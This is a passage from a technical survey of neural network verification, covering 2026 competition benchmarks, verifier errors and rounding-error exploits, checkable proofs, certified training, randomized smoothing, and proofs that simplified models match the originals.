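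The transformers in these proofs have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. In choosing the 200, the proposers had already excluded any that a simple method could prove or an attack could disprove.

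Other regions cover only small physical movements. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera on an indoor robot moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 such cases. It also proved all 18 properties for the image classifier VGG-16, but some of these let only one pixel change and keep over 150,000 input values fixed. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which round many internal values to −1 or 1.

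One benchmark, LinearizeNN, directly tests an approximation. Its network f steers a taxiing aircraft, and the simpler model g uses one linear function for each region of the inputs. The verifier checks whether f stays within a stated margin of g. Nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, settled all 60 problems, and the margin held in 59.

This was feasible because f has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. An image generator within the network turns these into a picture for the controller. The proofs therefore cover only the generator's pictures, and a real camera may produce others. The old standard file format couldn't express relations between outputs and inputs, so the proposers had to add a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. A format introduced in 2026 can describe several networks in one specification, which makes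 it easier to state that two networks agree.

Verifiers still run out of time on ordinary image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, all trained to make robustness easier to prove. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, using about 35 days of computation. The timeout rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks, and widening one network raised its timeouts from 658 to 1,433. Kaulen then chose 60 problems for the competition, weighted towards difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

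### Language models

In the competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, the proof does not cover the language model. That model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into a vector, its embedding, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input. The classifier recognises, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The proposers wrote variants of each sentence with changed letters, words or phrasing, and drew the smallest box containing all their embeddings. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

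α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems and found violations in 662. But a violating point in the box may not be the embedding of any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside a box for which the property holds.

Proofs about whole language models are harder to get. Attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products as well as single neurons. There are also too many possible texts to check one by one. To certify fairness properties, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) covers a continuous region of inputs instead of listing texts.

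That method represents the region as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the two-neuron example, the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) forms a zonotope with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), multiplied by x₁ and x₂. Because both coordinates share the same x₂, the zonotope preserves the dependence between them, which interval arithmetic loses. At each nonlinear layer, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds new directions to cover the approximation error.

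*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related construction to all of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For 20 of 50 texts, the method certified that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same when the text's embeddings change by up to 0.002.

These certificates are weaker than proofs because they rely on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the texts, but some certificates in the experiments were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no wrong certificates for 150 inputs to GPT-2 and a smaller model, each tested at three radii. By the rule of three, 150 independent inputs without an error support an error rate of at most 2%, but only if those inputs played no part in choosing the factor.

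A standard zonotope calculation needs no such factor. Ladner and Althoff apply one to language models, using the verifier CORA to enclose each layer's outputs in turn. The developers of NeuralSAT have also proposed ZonoGPT, a zonotope method for large GPT models.

Larger models also run into memory limits. If two layers have 100,000 neurons each, the linear functions that bound propagation uses to relate them can have 10 billion coefficients, which take up 40 GB at four bytes each. The graphics cards in the competition had at most 24 GB. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses this problem by spreading the work over several graphics cards.

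Verifying a region around one text also gives little information about other texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier with only black-box access may have to query every text up to the chosen length. It recommends restricting the claim to texts that follow a pattern, such as a fixed grammar, because a program can then group them into a finite number of states. It rejects the alternative of a global limit on the model's slope, because such limits become looser with every layer and enforcing a tight one would stop the model from focusing sharply on single tokens, which some tasks require.

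*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a specialised GPT-2 model that turns the description of a part into an ordered list of operations. Model checking treats each partial list as a state and each possible next operation as a step with a known probability. A program can then add up the probability of all lists that break a rule, including unlikely ones that random sampling would eventually produce. This is more practical for narrow models because they have fewer possible outputs. With ten operations and lists of five steps, the program would have to consider at most 100,000 lists, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 texts of five tokens.

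### Wrong answers

The tools gave 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track, 955 of them from Agate. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes many of these to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues count a missing or invalid counterexample as an incorrect result, just like a false proof, so the totals don't show how often verifiers gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN's single error was probably a rejected counterexample, because a false proof counts as an error only when another tool disproves it, and no tool gave an accepted answer on that problem.

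For the same reason, the count can miss false proofs. When tools disagree, a tool that returns "false" must supply a counterexample that the organisers can confirm. If no tool finds one, a wrong "true" earns 10 points.

The competition can accept an answer that proves little. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the highest and lowest values, and answers "true" if none of them violates the specification. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers unsound, but the competition accepted 204 of them.

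The vision transformer benchmark raises a similar doubt. A tool called ACT took first place by answering "true" on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. But the proposers had excluded images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that this makes the benchmark a poor test of soundness. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its answers on the 77 problems that α,β-CROWN did not prove may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

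*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem with networks trained to contain counterexamples that common attacks miss. Because these counterexamples are known in advance, they expose a false proof even if no tool can find them. The benchmark revealed bugs in leading verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every problem in the version for the previous competition had a counterexample, so any answer of "true" pointed to a bug.

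The 2026 version has 60 problems, with a mix of true and false properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of them, Vibecheck in 39 and PyRAT in seven, while SuperSimple's gradient search found none. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a property holds. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on this benchmark and another 86 on the sentence classifiers.

### Rounding errors

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about a deployed network because computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers around 100 million are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing. This makes the order of operations matter:

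(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic, both are 1. A network could compute this sum and behave well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A proof about the real-number function would cover only the good behaviour.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of operations on the machine running them, and these misled every verifier the researchers tested. Interval methods can correctly bound the exact output even though the verifier rounds, but the deployed program's output may differ from the exact one. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its makers don't promise this for graphics cards.

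A verifier could allow for the worst rounding error over every possible order of addition, but its bounds would be much looser. For a sum of 1,000 numbers of size 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard worst-case limit on the rounding error is about 0.06, and later layers can amplify that error. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for the deployed program are also much harder to compute.

Rounding complicates the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001 when the organisers run the network, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another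 tool's proof.

### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check, so that a verdict of "true" is as easy to confirm as a counterexample. Users then need to trust only the checker, which is especially useful when AI tools have written most of the verifier.

The proof is a list of cases with a certificate for each. In the two-neuron example, the specification was f ≤ 2.5, and f equals 2x₁ when both neurons are on. A counterexample in that case would need 2x₁ > 2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the second inequality gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 1 for the first inequality and 2 for the second. A checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers, adds them, and confirms that the result is a contradiction and that the cases cover every input.

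Proofs become large because every case needs its own certificate. If each case needed a thousand multipliers, a proof of the ACAS Xu property that took an average of 37,000 splits would contain about 37 million numbers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that large proofs use a lot of memory and that the verifier has to switch off any optimisation its proof format doesn't support.

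*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks proofs by removing steps that the final argument doesn't use. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average across benchmarks and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production* addresses the second problem by letting the verifier work on a smaller network. One part of the proof shows that the smaller network meets the specification, and the other shows that its outputs cover every output the original can produce. A program can check this proof, which applies the transfer rule from g to f.

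A verifier can also use its proofs to reduce the number of cases it has to check. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines the verifier Marabou with a solver for logic formulas. When PICID rules out a case, it uses the proof to find which on-or-off choices caused the contradiction, then skips other cases with the same choices. In the vast majority of tests, it produced valid proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read. It also clearly outperformed earlier tools that produce comparable proofs.

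The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make its own rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids this by writing the multipliers as fractions and checking them with exact arithmetic. Checkers that have been formally proved correct are the most trustworthy, but so far they handle only small networks. The competition doesn't yet require proofs for "true" answers, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

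Exact checking removes errors in the verifier, but the theorem it confirms is still about real numbers. A network like those of Szász and colleagues could have a valid certificate and still misbehave once deployed. In networks that use only integers, the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the numbers fit in memory. For other networks, the proof would have to model the arithmetic of the machine that runs them.

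## Training and altering models so that guarantees are easier to prove

The verifiers in the last two sections analyze a network without changing it. Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight, or wrap it in a procedure whose output has a provable property. Both approaches create a new model, which is usually less accurate.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. To make a classifier robust, a developer would like to lower the largest loss within distance ε of each training image. Finding that maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods estimate it. Adversarial training uses gradients to search the region for an input with a high loss, then trains on that loss. The true maximum may be higher, so a network can learn to classify the inputs this search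 finds and still fail on ones it misses. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the maximum.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that plain interval arithmetic works well for this. Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes the region as a box with centre c and half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns it into a box with

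centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The method applies ReLU to both ends of each interval and moves on to the next layer. At the output, it takes the lowest possible score of the correct label and subtracts the highest possible score of each wrong one. The loss depends on these worst-case leads. If they are all positive, the network is provably robust in that region.

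Interval bounds are loose for most networks, but gradient descent can change the weights until the bounds are tight. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂),

which is the earlier two-neuron example when w = 1. Let X be the square within 0.25 of (0.75, 0), and suppose that f should stay high there. For any w between 0 and 1, both neurons are always on in X, so f = 2x₁ and its minimum is 1. The interval lower bound is 1 − w/2. Changing w has no effect on an ordinary or adversarial loss in X, but it does affect a loss based on the interval bound. Gradient descent on that loss pushes w towards zero, where the bound is exact.

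The same change can reduce accuracy elsewhere. With w = 0, the network ignores x₂, so its output at (0, 1) drops from 1 to 0, which is a mistake if the task depends on x₂ there.

### Mixed losses and loose bounds

Training on interval bounds from the start is unstable, so developers begin with an ordinary loss and ε = 0, then gradually raise ε and the weight of the bound. The finished networks still lose a lot of accuracy. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) therefore studies losses that mix the two estimates. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses

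loss = α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

For small photographs, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used α = 0.004 with ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 with ε = 8/255. The SABR method applies interval arithmetic only to a smaller box around an adversarial input. Mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The proof comes from checking the trained network with a sound verifier that uses branch and bound.

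Training with tighter bounds, such as the linear ones in CROWN, has usually produced worse networks, even though tighter bounds ought to make better training targets. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) notes that most effective methods rely at least partly on intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. For instance, a tiny change in a weight can make CROWN switch a neuron's lower line from slope 0 to slope 1, which makes the bound jump. The other is that interval training makes a network's interval bounds nearly exact, as in the example with w, while other training does not.

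De Palma also points to evidence that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and to attempts to smooth their losses. The advantage of intervals may therefore come from easier optimisation and could shrink as optimisation improves.

### What the guarantees cost in accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that the label stays correct throughout the box of radius ε. Ladner and colleagues report both figures for the certified-training networks in the 2026 competition. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

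The table compares the competition's seven-layer networks with the strongest published results, including those in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). SortNet is a special architecture in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. If each input changes by at most ε, a lead of more than 2ε for the top score is therefore enough to prove robustness.

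| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2026 competition | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| | De Palma | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2026 competition | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2026 competition | 41.21% | 27.81% |
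| | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| | De Palma | 43.78% | 27.88% |

The competition network is the best of these on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. In the other two settings, published networks have higher certified accuracy, SortNet by about five percentage points and the TinyImageNet network of Kaulen and colleagues by about three. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, De Palma reached 28.17% standard and 13.96% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255.

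Certified accuracy can understate robustness because the verifier may time out on images where the network is robust. A wider competition network for CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, had 85.37% standard accuracy but only 60.28% certified accuracy. If the network is robust on every image where the verifier timed out, its robust accuracy is 74.6%, so the drop in certified accuracy doesn't show that widening the network made it less robust.

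Published figures are also biased upward because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this for their main results, as did De Palma. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings using separate CIFAR-10 images, the trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy were almost always worse.

### Averaging over noise

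Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any bounds on the network's internal values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To find g(x), add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in x, and take the label that f is most likely to return. If that label has probability p, above one half, then g returns it for every input within Euclidean distance

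R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof asks how much a shift δ in the input can reduce the label's probability. Among all classifiers that return the label with probability p around x, the one with the largest reduction has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability after the shift is

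Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. A shift of length 0.5 can reduce the probability to 0.91 at worst. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't justify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its label just beyond R.

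Since the theorem assumes nothing about f, it applies to networks far too large for a verifier to handle. On full-size ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 67%. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 12% and standard accuracy was 44%.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on samples. If f returns the same label for all N noisy copies of x, the earlier bound for failure-free tests applies, and 1 − p is at most 6.9/N with 99.9% confidence. Reducing the chance of a wrong certificate to one in a billion raises this limit only to 20.7/N, so three times as many samples would keep the limit the same. This takes far fewer samples than testing for a failure rate of one in a billion, because the certificate only needs p to be above one half.

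Large radii require many more samples. A radius of 4σ requires p to be about 0.99997, and establishing that at 99.9% confidence takes roughly 220,000 samples, all with the same label. A radius of 8σ would take about 10^16 samples.

The deployed program also has to sample, so it only approximates g. Near the edge of the certified region, the winning label may have a probability barely above one half. A vote among a limited number of samples can then give the wrong label or be inconclusive.

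### The radius per pixel

A Euclidean radius of 1.16 allows a large change to one pixel or tiny changes to all of them. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by η moves the image a distance of η√150,528, or about 388η, so the guarantee covers a change of about 0.003 to every value on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than a single step of 1/255, but the guarantee does cover changing any 87,000 of the values by one step.

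To guarantee 8/255 per value with the same p, the noise would need a σ of about 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that other kinds of noise can't solve this. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across the d input values, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation σ, the largest guaranteed change per value is at most

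(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q),

where q is the probability of the second most likely label. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this is about 0.009, three times the Gaussian guarantee. Uniform noise is much worse, because its limit shrinks as 1/d. With the same σ it can't guarantee more than about 0.00001 per value.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of its d inputs. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the noise in the total grows only as √d. Changing every input by η moves the total by dη, so a change of about σ/√d per input is enough to flip the label.

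Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out which shape of noise best suits a given set of allowed changes. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits Yang's and Kumar's groups with first noting that certified radii shrink as dimension increases. It also cites a proof that choosing different noise for each input doesn't remove the problem. Its own method smooths smaller pieces of the image in lower-dimensional spaces and derives a Euclidean certificate for the full image from the results. This reduces the shrinkage, but it depends on the pieces still containing enough information to classify the image.

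Higher resolution alone may do little harm. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies √d by four, but averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. If the enlarged image shows the same content, σ can be four times larger and the guarantee per value stays the same. The theorem is a bigger problem when the extra inputs carry new information, because averaging would destroy that information.

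### Whether the accuracy loss is inherent

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if high accuracy depends on small differences between inputs. Suppose a classifier has two inputs. x₁ is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the correct label 90% of the time. x₂ is 0.01 or −0.01, and its sign matches 99% of the time. A classifier that uses x₂ can be 99% accurate, but one whose label never changes when the inputs move by up to 0.02 has to ignore the sign of x₂, so it can be at most 90% accurate, however good the verifier or the training method.

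For photographs, however, large, stable features may be enough for accurate classification, since people can still recognise the objects in most photographs after every pixel value has changed by 8/255.

Some of the measured loss came from poor training. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines linear and interval bounds, its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 71.52% to 76.78%, and its certified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%. De Palma trained each network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher network. Averaged over six runs, this raised standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Both figures could not have risen if the earlier networks had already been at an inherent limit.

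Comparing the students with their teachers also helps separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to making robustness provable. At 2/255, De Palma's teacher had 88.23% standard accuracy and withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.26% of test images, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500. The student withstood the attacks on slightly fewer images, 70.71%, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500. The student's standard accuracy was almost seven points lower, and its robustness was easier to prove, but it was no more resistant to known attacks. At 8/255, the drop in standard accuracy was 23 points. Unknown attacks might defeat the teacher more often, in which case some of the lost accuracy would also bring real robustness.

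The evidence for a deeper limit is strongest at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress there had stalled, and that the original interval method reached 35.35% certified accuracy after retuning. Newer methods for ReLU networks have added only about half a percentage point. SortNet reached 40.39%, so the limit doesn't apply to every architecture, and De Palma suspects that it comes from ReLU networks themselves.

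Interval training also limits network size. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), interval bounds exploded in a deeper network at 8/255. MTL-IBP behaved like adversarial training with a small α, and training became unstable with a larger one. No setting gave more than negligible certified accuracy with interval bounds. Part of the accuracy gap may therefore come from having to use smaller networks.

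### Certificates for the wrong model

A certificate for a smoothed classifier g doesn't apply to the classifier f inside it. The one-input spike from the first section gives an extreme example, in which f labels an input "unsafe" if the spike function exceeds 0.1 there and "safe" otherwise. At x = 0.5, the top of the spike, f returns "unsafe". With noise of σ = 0.5, the noisy input lands in the unsafe interval only about 0.14% of the time, so g returns "safe" and the theorem certifies that label for inputs within about 1.49 of x. The certificate is correct for g, but anyone who relied on it to deploy f would miss the only region where f is unsafe.

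Certified training has the same restriction. De Palma's teacher and student differ by 6.68 points in standard accuracy at 2/255, so they must label at least 6.68% of the test images differently. On those images, a proof that the student's label is stable can't establish the teacher's label, even for the unperturbed image.

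## Proving that a simpler model matches the original

Extending a proof about a student network to its teacher requires a proven bound on the difference between their outputs that holds for every input in a region X. Verifiers can sometimes provide this bound.

### Subtracting one network from the other

To prove that |f − g| ≤ δ on X, a verifier has to show that the difference network h(x) = f(x) − g(x) stays between −δ and δ for every x in X.

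Ordinary verifiers are bad at proving that two networks' outputs stay close. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) built a difference network from two identical copies of one network, so its output h was zero for every input. The verifier ReluVal ran for several hours without proving that h stays close to zero. DeepPoly, which isn't complete, couldn't prove it in any amount of time.

The bound on the difference becomes loose at the first undecided ReLU. Let f(x) = g(x) = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately, so at x = 0 it allows the first to be 1/2 while the second is 0. Without splitting, the verifier can't get the bound below 1/2, although the true difference is zero. Deeper networks add more of these errors, and h has as many neurons to split as f and g together.

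### Following the difference through the layers

Paulsen and colleagues instead pair each neuron of f with the matching neuron of g and bound the difference within each pair. Suppose the values y_f and y_g enter a layer, and let Δ = y_f − y_g. The layer computes W_f y_f + b_f in one network and W_g y_g + b_g in the other. These differ by

W_f Δ + (W_f − W_g) y_g + (b_f − b_g).

Both networks receive the same input, so Δ starts at zero, and any later difference must come from differences in their weights and constants. A ReLU never enlarges a difference. If its inputs in the two networks differ by 0.1, its outputs differ by at most 0.1, in the same direction.

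For example, take f(x) = ReLU(2.1x) and g(x) = ReLU(2x), again with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts f between 0 and 2.1 and g between 0 and 2, so it can only bound f − g between −2 and 2.1. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.1x before the ReLU, which bounds the difference after the ReLU between −0.1 and 0.1. The true range is 0 to 0.1. For two identical networks, every term in the formula is zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a two-input case in which the final bound is [0, 0], which proves the two copies equivalent.

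When the bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region and tries again. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on networks whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 claims about the size of the difference, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413. For digit images in which every pixel could change by up to three grey levels, it settled all 100 problems on a network with three layers of 100 neurons, but only 22 of 100 on a network with four layers of 1,024.

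Differences can still grow with depth, because each layer multiplies Δ by W_f. If the absolute values of the weights into every neuron add up to 3, a difference of 0.001 could become 59 after ten more layers. The method also needs a sensible way to pair the neurons of f with those of g. It works best when g is a rounded or lightly pruned copy of f, and helps little when g is a program or a decision tree.

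### When a small difference changes the label

Two classifiers can give nearly the same score to every class and still choose different labels if the top two scores are almost tied. Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, shifts the boundaries between classes at least slightly. The pruned and original classifiers therefore usually disagree somewhere in a large region of inputs, and when they do, no verifier can prove that they agree on the whole region.

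Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, that tracking the difference between f and g doesn't help prove this claim, even where it is true. Suppose f's top score leads by 0.01, and the difference bound allows that lead to change by 0.1. Then g's lead could be negative, so the bound can't prove that g has the same top class. In their experiments, tracking the difference slowed these proofs down.

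They proposed a weaker claim, that g agrees with f wherever f is confident. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. If the top class has probability at least p, its score leads every other score by at least

ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 this is about 2.2. If no score differs by more than 1.09 between f and g, g must choose the same label as f.

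Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned networks attractive. Their tool, VeryDiff, proved 77 claims of agreement, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the claims that both proved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. The claims covered boxes of inputs, measured in standard deviations, that were much larger than the usual neighbourhood of one data point.

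However, some of these guarantees cover very little. For three of the networks, neither tool could prove agreement where f's confidence was below 99.99999%. The guarantees therefore don't cover inputs on which f is uncertain, which may be the ones a safety engineer most wants to know about.

### Polynomials for encrypted data

An approximation can also be necessary because f can't run where it is needed. The encryption scheme CKKS lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but only by adding, multiplying and rotating lists of numbers. Engineers therefore replace each activation function with a polynomial. A polynomial can follow ReLU closely over a chosen range, but its error grows without limit as inputs move further outside that range.

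Engineers usually choose the range by running sample data through the network and noting the values that occur. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, showed that new inputs can exceed a range chosen this way. They set the ranges for a digit classifier using one collection of handwritten digits, then tested it on another. Of the new, unaltered images, 5.18% pushed some value out of range. For a larger network that classifies photographs, they searched over small rotations and added noise, and found an out-of-range version of 46.7% of the images. When they ran a subset of the out-of-range digits through the encrypted network, every one caused arithmetic errors.

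Their own method proves that, for every allowed input, the values entering each polynomial stay within the range it was fitted on. For each layer, a verifier bounds the values that can enter it, allowing for the errors of the polynomials in earlier layers. The method then fits a polynomial over that range and bounds its error. Finally, it tracks the difference between f and the polynomial network g through all the layers to bound |f − g| for every allowed input. Test accuracy fell from 77.28% to 75.13% on the larger photograph network and hardly changed on the other three. The proof assumes that one numerical routine correctly finds the peaks of each polynomial, and the encryption adds a separate small random error.

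### Smaller networks that never underestimate

To prove that f stays below a limit, g doesn't have to be close to f. It only has to be at least as large everywhere, because then g ≤ c implies f ≤ c. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build such a g by merging neurons. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

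The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each input, 2 and −1, and counts twice in the output:

g(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

Since the inputs are never negative, raising a weight cannot lower the result, so g ≥ f. The maximum is 4 for g and 3 for f. If the limit is 5, checking g proves that f is safe. If the limit is 3.5, the verifier reports (1, 0) as a violation, but f is only 3 there. The method detects this false alarm by running f on that input, then splits a merged neuron and repeats the check.

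In a deep network, raising one neuron's value may lower the output. Elboher and colleagues therefore copy each neuron up to four times, so that every copy pushes the output in one direction only. They then merge copies of the same kind. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons per layer.

Such a small network is rarely accurate enough. In one example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 for an input, the merged network outputs 6, and a partly split version outputs 1. On the ACAS Xu networks, the abstractions that finally settled a property had an average of 268.8 neurons, compared with 310 in the original. That 13% reduction still saved time in most cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* uses a different merging rule, which groups neurons with similar bounds over the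 inputs being checked and lets the merged neuron take any value in their common range.

The construction guarantees that the smaller network g satisfies g ≥ f for every input, but it doesn't limit how far g can exceed f. Such a g serves one specification and may otherwise approximate f poorly.

### Controllers that see the state instead of the picture

A controller that steers from camera images has thousands of inputs, but the system it steers may have only a position and a velocity. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) train small controllers to imitate an image-based one, but with the position and velocity as their inputs. Training also limits how steeply their outputs change with their inputs, which makes them easier to verify. For each small controller, a tool computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states.

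That part is proved, but the match between the controllers is not, because the camera's mapping from states to images has no known formula. Geng and colleagues measure the gap with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. They run both controllers from the same random starting states and record the largest distance between the two paths in each run. With 99 runs, a further random run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of these distances, where the probability is taken over all 100 runs. They then widen the proved set by this distance and check that it still lies inside the goal.

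The combined guarantee is only as strong as the sampled part, so it has the usual limits of testing. The small controller adds a description of where the system goes. Geng and colleagues applied the method to three standard control problems: an inverted pendulum, a car in a valley and a pole balanced on a cart.

### Trees and programs

A decision tree applies a series of tests to single inputs, such as whether x₃ is above 0.4, and gives a fixed answer at the end of each path. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to copy a network that plays a game or controls a machine. Training gives most weight to the situations in which a wrong move does the most harm. The researchers proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of the game Pong and that another keeps a pole on a cart stable. They did not prove that either tree matches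 its network, which was unnecessary because the tree can replace the network.

MIPS, published in 2024 by Eric Michaud and colleagues, converts small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into Python programs. It turns the network's internal values into a finite set of states, then searches for simple formulas that reproduce the steps between them. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The evidence that a program matches its network comes from tests, not from a proof.

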